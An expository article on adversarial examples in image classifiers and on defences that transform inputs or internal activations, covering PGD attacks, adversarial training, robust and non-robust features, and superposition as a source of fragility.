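# Making neural networks robust by changing how inputs and activations are represented

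## What are fragile regions, and what does it mean to re-represent an input?

Neural networks that classify images can label nearly every photograph in a test correctly and still mislabel one that has been altered too slightly for a person to notice. An input altered on purpose to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. The most widely studied defence retrains the network on these examples. Another family of defences changes how the image is represented, either before it enters the network or in the network's activations, so that the small alteration no longer changes the network's answer.

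The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they chose. AlexNet labelled every altered picture they displayed "ostrich", though a person could hardly see what had changed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the example that textbooks still reprint. They started with a photograph that another network, GoogLeNet, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered each number in the image by 0.007, whichever would increase the network's error. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

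We can't infer much from a high test score about how the network behaves on images very close to a test image, and its confidence doesn't help us detect errors there. Perturbations made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations against one classifier of handwritten digits, enlarged them somewhat, and tested a second classifier, trained on entirely different images, on the results. It got 43% of them wrong, against about 3% for random noise of the same size.

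### Inputs, scores and boundaries

A classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to an input x, where x is a list of n numbers. For testing, most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, so k is 10. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n is 3,072. The input space is the set of all lists of n numbers, and each image is a point in it.

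A network computes f in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list, and these intermediate numbers are the activations. The last layer gives one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the network is right. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two top scores tie. The fragile regions lie near this boundary. They are the parts of input space (or of the space of activations at some layer) where a small change alters the label.

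*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two kinds of dots on a page, separated by a straight line. A small square around each dot represents all the perturbed versions of that dot. The line separates the dots but cuts through several of the squares, and the corners on the wrong side of the line are adversarial examples. A boundary that goes around every square has to bend much more.

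Researchers disagreed early on about the shape of fragile regions. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they are rare pockets, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit image steadily along one harmful direction and found that the network misclassified it over long unbroken stretches. That was one plot from one network, but it fits the fact that perturbations carry over between networks, which would be surprising if each network had its own small pockets. The shape matters for any remedy because slightly jittering the input would move it out of a tiny pocket but not out of a broad region.

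### How small is small?

A statement about robustness needs a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation, and a budget ε, which is the largest size allowed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the network receives these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and change every other value in the image by as much at the same time. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, but the usual L2 budget for the same images is only 0.5. That is enough to change every value by a little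 over 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, or to change a single value by half the scale. Robustness measured under one norm therefore can't be substituted for robustness measured under the other.

The budget limits the size of a change but not who chooses its direction, and the direction matters more than the size. Serban, Poll and Visser's survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) distinguishes adversarial inputs from other shifts in the data by the intention behind them. It traces the practice to 2004, when researchers got past spam filters by deliberately changing the text of an e-mail. In one experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, chosen to fool a small digit classifier, made it misclassify every image, while larger random noise of 0.1 per pixel made it misclassify none.

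A single unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if the weights have average size m and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. This change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Random shifts mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of n. For a CIFAR-10 image and weights of equal size, the attacker's perturbation moves the sum about 55 times as far as a typical random one of the same size per value.

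Corruptions such as blur, fog or heavy file compression aren't designed to fool a network, but they can be large. Blurring a sharp edge may shift pixels by a hundred levels, far outside a budget of eight. A network that handles one kind of change well may handle another badly.

### Putting a transformation in front

Rounding the input to 8 bits would have undone the famous attack on the panda image. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article for general readers, Goodfellow explained that he and his co-authors had changed the high-precision numbers that enter the network by so little that the 8-bit version of the picture stayed the same.

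Rounding is a transformation T, a rule that turns one representation of the image into another. With T in front, the system that users meet is no longer f but the composite

g(x) = f(T(x)).

The attacker perturbs x before T is applied, so robustness is a property of g as a whole. If T(x + δ) equals T(x) for every perturbation δ within the budget, then g has the same output for all of them, even if f is fragile.

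Coarser rounding can remove a perturbation or enlarge it. Suppose T keeps only eight evenly spaced levels out of the original 256. A pixel value of 80 becomes 73, as does every value from 72 to 88, so perturbing that pixel by up to eight levels has no effect. But 90 also becomes 73, while 92 becomes 109, so a change of two levels becomes a change of 36.

Every useful transformation T is sensitive to small changes at some inputs. If T gave identical outputs for every pair of inputs within ε of each other, any image could be changed into any other in steps of ε without changing the output, so T would turn every image into the same picture. A designer can at best put the sensitive places where real images seldom fall, or where crossing them doesn't change the label.

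The same idea works inside the network. We can split f into an early part f₁ and a late part f₂ and put the transformation between them, which gives g(x) = f₂(T(f₁(x))), where T acts on activations instead of pixels. Methods differ in whether T acts on the input or on activations, and in whether people specify its rule ("designed") or fit it to data ("learned").

| | Designed | Learned |
|---|---|---|
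| **Input** | Round each colour value to one of a few levels | Pass the image through a model trained to remove noise, then classify the result (purification) |
| **Internal** | Replace any activation that lies close to its average value with the average | Train an extra module that turns some activations up and others down |

The categories overlap a little. For instance, the averages in the lower left cell come from data, but people chose how to use them.

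The first paper on the subject includes a learned re-representation. Szegedy and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, and put a simple classifier on top of its encoding without adjusting the encoding further. Reducing this classifier's accuracy to zero took an average change of 0.086 per pixel, a modest improvement over the 0.058 and 0.065 needed for two ordinary networks. A plain linear classifier with its weights held very small was more resistant, needing a change of 0.14, but it got 20% of unaltered test digits wrong.

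### Finding the worst perturbation

To test g, we search for perturbations that break it. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the network's scores are, and its gradient shows how slightly increasing each input value would change the loss.

1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
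2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed further than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label, α the step size and Π the pulling back. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 during training, which is enough for a value to travel from one end of its allowance to the other. The panda perturbation was a one-step version, with a single move of the full size ε.

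Attacks that take more steps find more adversarial examples. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They trust PGD as a search mainly because they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and the final losses clustered tightly. They conceded that there might be isolated, much worse perturbations that following gradients doesn't find, so 45.8% is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under a better attack.

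PGD also needs useful gradients. Rounding is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a naive PGD attack on g stalls even when there are many adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and much of the dispute over transformations is about it.

### The standard to beat

A defended network needs two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images it labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Both are necessary. If a transformation replaced every CIFAR-10 image with the same grey square, perturbations would not change g's output, but g would label only 10% of the images correctly.

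Adversarial training is the method that sets the bar on both. For each batch of training images, one runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, swaps the images for their perturbed versions, keeps the correct labels, and makes an ordinary training update. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts,

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and δ ranges over the perturbations within the budget. The inner part is the attack and the outer part is the training.

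The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that training a digit classifier on one-step examples cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained only on one-step examples with a large budget had no robustness against PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on seven-step PGD, reached the 45.8% above and had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

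Those are figures from 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 with 300 million synthetic training images, and they estimated that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. They measured the 74% with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. From a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also score only about 90% on the attacked images, because some of those images no longer match their labels, so 100% isn't the right target.

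*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Bunzel also notes that the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. The leading entry is a hybrid that applies MeanSparse, an internal transformation of the kind in the lower left cell of the table, to an adversarially trained network.

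A transformation can be proposed as a replacement for adversarial training or as an addition to it, and the two claims call for different comparisons. A replacement has to match those two numbers, or at least offer a better trade-off between them with less computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes an addition, a plug-in that alters activations, so it compares adversarially trained networks with and without the plug-in. It reports better robustness and a modest loss of clean accuracy. I expect this smaller claim to be easier to establish, since the underlying network is already robust.

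Three questions follow. Why does the form of a representation affect how far a small change travels through a network? Do any of the four kinds of transformation raise robust accuracy, alone or on top of adversarial training? And how can we tell whether robust accuracy has improved, when a transformation that removes a perturbation may also disable the attack's search for one?

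## Why would the choice of representation affect robustness?

A perturbation leaves a network's answer unchanged if it doesn't reduce the margin to zero. Robustness at a given image therefore depends on how large the margin is and how quickly a perturbation can shrink it, and changing the representation changes both.

### Margin and sensitivity

Let M(x) be the margin of g(x) = f(T(x)) when the input is x, and let m be the margin at the unperturbed image. Suppose that the margin changes at most L times as fast as the input. In symbols, for every perturbation δ,

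|M(x + δ) − M(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖.

A perturbation δ reduces the margin m by at most L‖δ‖, where L is the sensitivity (or Lipschitz constant). The margin therefore stays positive, and the answer stays the same, whenever ‖δ‖ is less than m/L.

If the margin is a linear function of the inputs, M(x) = w·x + b, then m/L is the exact distance to the decision boundary. L is the length of w under the L2 norm. Under the L∞ norm, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because the attacker can shift every input at once. In a deep network, m/L is only a lower bound on this distance. The margin may fall more steeply in some places than in others, and L is set by the steepest place, so the nearest adversarial example can be much further away than m/L.

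A transformation T helps when it reduces the sensitivity to perturbations by a larger factor than it reduces the margin. Suppose the margin is 2x₁ + 10x₂, and a typical image has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, which gives a margin of 3. An attacker who can change both inputs by up to ε can lower the margin by 12ε, so the sensitivity is 12 and the answer holds up to ε = 0.25. If T deletes x₂, the margin falls to 2 and the sensitivity to 2, so the answer holds up to ε = 1. If T deletes x₁ instead, the margin falls to 1 and the sensitivity to 10, so the answer holds only up to ε = 0.1. Both deletions remove information and reduce the effect of a perturbation, but only deleting x₂ improves robustness, because it divides the sensitivity by 6 and the margin by only 1.5.

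A transformation improves robustness only if it shrinks perturbations more than it shrinks margins. A denoising model placed in front of a classifier has to meet the same condition, which is why researchers measure how much diffusion models shrink perturbations.

Scaling all inputs by the same factor does not improve robustness. If T divides every input by ten, the perturbation that reaches the network is ten times smaller, but so are the differences between images of cats and dogs. A linear classifier with unchanged weights then has a tenth of the margin and a tenth of the sensitivity. If training makes the weights ten times larger, both return to their old values, and m/L is the same throughout. A large margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness, because doubling all the scores doubles both the margin and the sensitivity.

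An invertible change of basis does not remove perturbations. Suppose T rewrites an image as a list of coefficients for wave patterns of different frequencies. If we can rebuild every image exactly from its coefficients, we can rebuild a perturbed image too. For any network f that works on pixels, another network can take the coefficients, undo T, and then apply f, and it will have the same adversarial examples. If T is a rotation of the input space, it also preserves L2 distances. A change of basis can still be a useful first step if a later step deletes or rounds some of the coefficients. It may also lead training to a different network, but that network is not guaranteed to be more robust.

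### Accurate evidence that is easy to overturn

Nothing in ordinary training favors evidence with a high ratio of margin to sensitivity. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a classification task in which the most accurate evidence is also very fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, the strong feature, equals y with a probability of, say, 95%, and otherwise equals −y. The other d inputs are weak features, each equal to η·y plus random noise of variance 1, where η is a small number.

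With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign agrees with the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03·y, and averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise moves it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses this sign has a clean accuracy of about 99.9%.

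An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06·y from every weak feature. Each feature moves by at most 6% of its random spread, but the mean of their average changes from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and the classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. A budget of 0.03 is enough to reduce it to guessing. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time under either attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

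The margin rule gives the same result. Both classifiers have a sensitivity of 1, since shifting every input by ε shifts both the average and the strong feature by ε. But the typical margin is 0.03 for the average and 1 for the strong feature. A transformation that deleted the weak features would lower clean accuracy by about 5 points and raise robust accuracy by about 95 points.

In this task, no transformation can avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error rate of e, including one that transforms its input first, has a robust accuracy of at most 19e when the budget is at least 2η. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

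The factor of 19 arises because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Take an input with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. After the attack, it looks just like a natural input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give both inputs the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Natural inputs with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the data, and the attacked inputs that resemble them come from the other 95%. For each natural input of this kind that the classifier gets wrong, it can therefore get 19 attacked ones right. More training data wouldn't change this, since the conflict is in the distribution itself.

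Tsipras and colleagues also compared training methods on the task, with a slightly larger η. A standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained on the ordinary loss has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. When the same classifier is trained on the adversarial loss, its clean and robust accuracy both match those of the strong feature. In this task, adversarial training finds a representation that a person who knew the features could have written down directly.

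They trained a linear classifier in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using only the pixels that were relatively well correlated with the label. The classifier was robust. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Selecting pixels this way is a small example of a designed input transformation that improves robustness without adversarial training. But in MNIST a single pixel can be good evidence about the digit, and it's much less clear which pixels of a photograph one should delete to make a classifier of cats and dogs robust.

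### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain the same mixture of sturdy and fragile evidence. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label,

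E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget,

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the robust condition is called a useful, non-robust feature. The definition does not depend on whether a person can see the feature, and training a network only for accuracy does not favor features that people can see.

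To test whether such features matter in practice, they built two kinds of altered training set from CIFAR-10. The "robust" set was meant to keep only what an adversarially trained network uses. They trained such a network with an L2 budget of 0.5 and recorded each training image's activations in the last layer before the scores. For each training image x, they then picked another training image at random, adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x, and gave it x's label. Because the starting image was random, whatever the network ignored should be unrelated to the label.

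They then trained new networks on the altered images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered test images and on adversarial versions of those images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
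| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The control shows that robustness depends on which network's activations the new images reproduce, and that rebuilding images is not enough by itself. Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%, with no adversarial examples in the new network's training. The procedure is still a poor replacement for adversarial training, because it needs an adversarially trained network to begin with, and at the larger budget the new network keeps less than a third of that network's robust accuracy.

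The other altered set tests whether fragile features are useful for classification. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong label, then used PGD to find a small perturbation (L2 budget 0.5) that made an ordinary network give that label. They put the perturbed image into the training set under the wrong label. To a person, these images look mislabeled, such as a dog labeled "cat". When they chose the wrong labels at random, a new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

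With random labels, the perturbation may add a little robust evidence for the new label, and the network could learn from that. A second version of the training set therefore gave every class the label of the next class in the list, so a network that learned from visible shapes would learn consistently wrong answers. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the original test images correctly. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels. So patterns that look like noise to a person must carry real information about the classes.

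This account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar pictures learn similar fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses these features misleads both. Among five architectures, those that learned more from the mislabelled set were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the original network, which supports the idea. But fragile features aren't the only possible cause of adversarial examples. The same paper mentions that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and don't teach a new network anything useful.

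Researchers disagree about whether these patterns should be called features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt images from robust and ordinary networks as Ilyas and colleagues had done, but also trained on them in three ways that don't use labels. These were matching two altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on top of what each network had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, contrastive learning on the "robust" images gave 77.5% of the accuracy it gave on the original images. On the "non-robust" images the figure was 7.4%, compared with 64.5% for training with labels. They conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

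That result affects how we should interpret the patterns more than whether a defence should remove them, since an ordinary classifier trained with labels does use them. Li and colleagues' results on the "robust" images are more damaging to the argument about robustness. They report that classifiers trained on these images show only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget, and that networks trained on them without labels are largely non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues had measured robustness under the L2 norm, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the robustness gained by cleaning up the training data evidently depends on the norm, the attack and the training method.

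In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) give a reason to doubt that fragile features can be removed without affecting robust ones. They suspected that many fragile features respond to small parts of larger, meaningful patterns, such as the whiskers of a cat. To check, they trained a network on a mislabelled dataset from which it could learn only fragile features, then tested it on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should be informative. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should do no better than guessing.

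On CIFAR-10, it classified between 21% and 24% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The stricter version, with labels reassigned by a fixed rule, scored between 11% and 14%, only slightly above guessing. On nine-class ImageNet, though, the same version scored between 22% and 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. So at least some fragile features are tied to sturdy ones. Under the margin rule, a filter that removes fine detail lowers the sensitivity but may also lower the margin.

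### Distance, dimension and spectral features

A classifier may measure distance differently from the perturbation budget. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this mismatch in a case simple enough to solve exactly, where two classes form bell-shaped clouds with centres at μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier is the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which gives a direction more weight if the data vary little along it.

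Suppose two classes are centred at ±1 in coordinate A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and at ±0.1 in coordinate B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each centre lies two standard deviations from the midpoint in both coordinates, so A and B are equally informative. The classifier gives A a weight of 4 and B a weight of 40. A change of 0.1 in B cancels everything that B contributes, while the same change in A cancels only a tenth of what A contributes. For a given total variance, vulnerability is provably lowest when the data vary equally in all directions, so that the classifier measures distance in the same way as the attacker. Adversarial training brings the two measures closer together by making the classifier act as if B were noisier than it is.

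Rescaling the data doesn't have this effect. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a common first step in data analysis, makes A and B look identical to the classifier. But the attacker still perturbs the original values, so rescaling multiplies a perturbation of B by 20 and one of A by 2.

The number of inputs matters too, at least under the L∞ norm. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, averaging d weak features reaches 99.9% accuracy once their strength, η, is 3/√d. With more features, each can be weaker and the average still works, but a smaller perturbation can overturn it. The attacker needs a perturbation of 0.06 with 10,000 inputs, but only about 0.015 with 150,528, the number in a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph.

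The same square root appears in a network before training. Designers usually give a unit with n inputs random starting weights of typical size 1/√n, so that its output has about the same size whatever n is. The unit's L∞ sensitivity is the sum of the absolute values of these weights, which is roughly √n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) is about this relation between dimension and first-order vulnerability, the vulnerability that the gradient predicts.

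The assumption about the weights is essential. If we enlarge a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four and give each copy a quarter of the original weight, the number of inputs quadruples but the sum of the absolute weights stays the same. Extra inputs make a network less robust when its output depends on more weak evidence as a result, so shrinking the images doesn't necessarily protect it.

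Some theorists have made the stronger claim that, for certain distributions of high-dimensional data, every possible decision boundary passes close to a large share of the points. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this can't fully explain why image classifiers are vulnerable, because people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on the standard image datasets.

We can also turn the question round, and start from a distance and ask which features are robust with respect to it. Garg, Sharan and colleagues took this approach in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018). Treat each image in a collection as a point, and draw a link between any two points that are closer than some chosen distance. A feature F gives every point a number. If F is robust, points with a link between them have similar numbers, so the sum of

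(F(i) − F(j))²

over all linked pairs i and j is small. A constant F makes the sum zero but tells us nothing, so we also require the values to average zero and to have a fixed spread. The F that minimises the sum is then an eigenvector of a matrix that records the links, called the graph Laplacian, which is where the word "spectral" comes from. When the points form two clumps with few links between them, F is positive on one clump and negative on the other.

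This construction assumes a distance that matches the attacker's budget and a collection dense enough to contain links at that distance. If no two images are that close, the sum is zero for every feature and the method can't rank them. The construction also doesn't use labels, so a spectral feature can be robust without being useful. For example, the two clumps might be bright and dark photographs when the task is to tell cats from dogs.

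### Superposition

The explanations so far attribute fragility to evidence in the data. Research on superposition investigates whether it comes from how a network stores that evidence. If it does, the natural place to apply a transformation is inside the network, and methods that alter activations have a clearer target.

In this research, a feature is a direction in the activation space of a layer. If feature j has direction vⱼ and is present with strength aⱼ, the activations are roughly the sum

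h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

A layer with d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Superposition is the encoding of more than d features in such a layer, which forces some of the directions to overlap. Reading off feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ (taken to have length 1) gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

This extra sum is called interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because only a few features are present at once, but an attacker can make it large by choosing a combination of features that never occurs in ordinary data. Networks commonly represent more features than they have dimensions. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes the scores of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

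Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the effect in a task where they could compute the true label after any perturbation. Each input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest total. A network compresses the input with a narrow layer, h = Wₑx, and computes the score of class c as w_c·h. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer while the same block still had the largest total.

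The best perturbation for moving an input from class a to class b follows from one line of algebra. A perturbation δ changes the score difference between b and a by

(w_b − w_a)ᵀWₑδ.

Among all perturbations of a given length, the one parallel to Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a) makes this largest, so the optimal perturbation is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a).

The length of the vector Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a) is the sensitivity L for this pair of classes, and the formula is the linear case of the margin rule under the L2 norm. The attacker's best change to each input number is proportional to the overlap between that number's direction in the narrow layer and w_b − w_a. If the evidence for a third class overlaps with this difference, the best attack changes that evidence too.

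One example in the paper's appendix represents three classes in two dimensions, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, −1)/√2, and uses the same directions to read the scores. Suppose an input has one unit of evidence for class 2 and none for the others. The best attack towards class 1 changes the three amounts of evidence in the proportions 1 : −1 : √2, so it changes the evidence for class 3 most. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves 0.25 units for class 1, 0.75 for class 2 and 0.35 for class 3. Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the scores of classes 1 and 2 are now both 0.5, and the slightest further push makes the network answer "class 1". With three dimensions and directions at right angles, each score would equal the evidence for its class, so a perturbation could change the answer only by changing which class has the most evidence.

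If v₃ is (1, 1)/√2 instead, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 doesn't affect class 3. Both arrangements use the same two dimensions, so the attack depends on the angles between the directions as well as the number of dimensions. This matters for defences and certificates that rely on low-rank layers, because limiting the number of dimensions doesn't determine those angles.

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, to compare the formula with the perturbations that PGD finds. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, against about 0 for random directions. This agreement is less striking given that, in a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients of a closely related loss. Adding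 a nonlinear step to the output hardly changed the similarity. Perturbations from Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, had a similarity of 0.55 to the formula in the largest network.

The controls are better evidence than the formula that superposition matters, since the formula holds whether or not the directions overlap. When the narrow layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget tested. With a layer of two numbers, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, and with a layer of five numbers, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Another control kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training, and attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

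Overlap can also explain why attacks transfer. If the directions in one network are a rotated copy of those in another, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best perturbation of the input. Rotating the activations is therefore no defence, and neither is rotating the inputs. Two networks should share their weaknesses if the data force them into the same arrangement. To vary how strongly the data constrain the arrangement, the experimenters changed how often the classes' inputs occurred together. With independent inputs, networks with different random starts arrived at different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred together in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When a single cyclic pattern governed all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

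### From toy networks to image classifiers

The toy network has no hidden structure apart from its narrow layer, so little else could cause its vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into image classifiers, just before the scores, and tested whether the overlaps between class directions predict how an attack changes the scores of the classes not involved in it. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

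They found a similar pattern without an inserted layer. Weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small during training, can make a network use few of its dimensions. When they increased weight decay, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in a 384-dimensional layer dropped from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations concern the form attacks take, not whether less overlap makes an image classifier harder to attack. Another result from the same experiments suggests that in this layer it doesn't. As the inserted layer grew from two to ten dimensions, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but robust accuracy under an L∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability isn't just a side effect of low capacity. But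 the figures also mean that a classifier with room for every class is still fragile, so most of the weakness must come from somewhere else, possibly from overlaps in earlier layers. The researchers describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability, and they note that attacks will exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) consider the more ambitious possibility that superposition is the main cause. Their toy network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. It represents more features when fewer are present at a time, so they could control superposition through the data. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Making networks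 robust also reduced superposition. After adversarial training, networks represented fewer features per dimension, and in the one pair of networks examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one.

No one can yet count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition indirectly in ResNet-18. These approximate a layer's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of entries, the approximation was more accurate for networks that had undergone stronger adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images in the last stage of the network. One-step attacks raised the number by only about 2%. These results are consistent with the idea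 that attacks exploit overlapping features, but the evidence is indirect because the ResNet-18 experiments varied robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to test whether changing superposition would affect robustness in that network.

Superposition also gives a reason to expect that making a network more robust will lower its accuracy on clean inputs. Superposition allows a layer to hold many more features than it has dimensions, and Gorton and Lewis point out that removing it to improve robustness also reduces the network's capacity.

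In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network discards fragile features and then has fewer left to store. He used the same kind of toy network, but made 70 of the 100 features fragile by multiplying them by 0.2, so that a perturbation of a given size could easily swamp them. He multiplied the other 30 by 6.0. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 fragile features at each of the four sparsity levels he tried, while ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels.

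The result is remarkably clean, but the experiment's design makes a clean result likely. A large feature is 30 times the size of a small one and counts up to 900 times as much in the squared error that the network minimises, so discarding the small features adds very little error. The network also reconstructs its inputs rather than classifying them, and "fragile" here means only "small". Elimadi says the next step is to test real networks.

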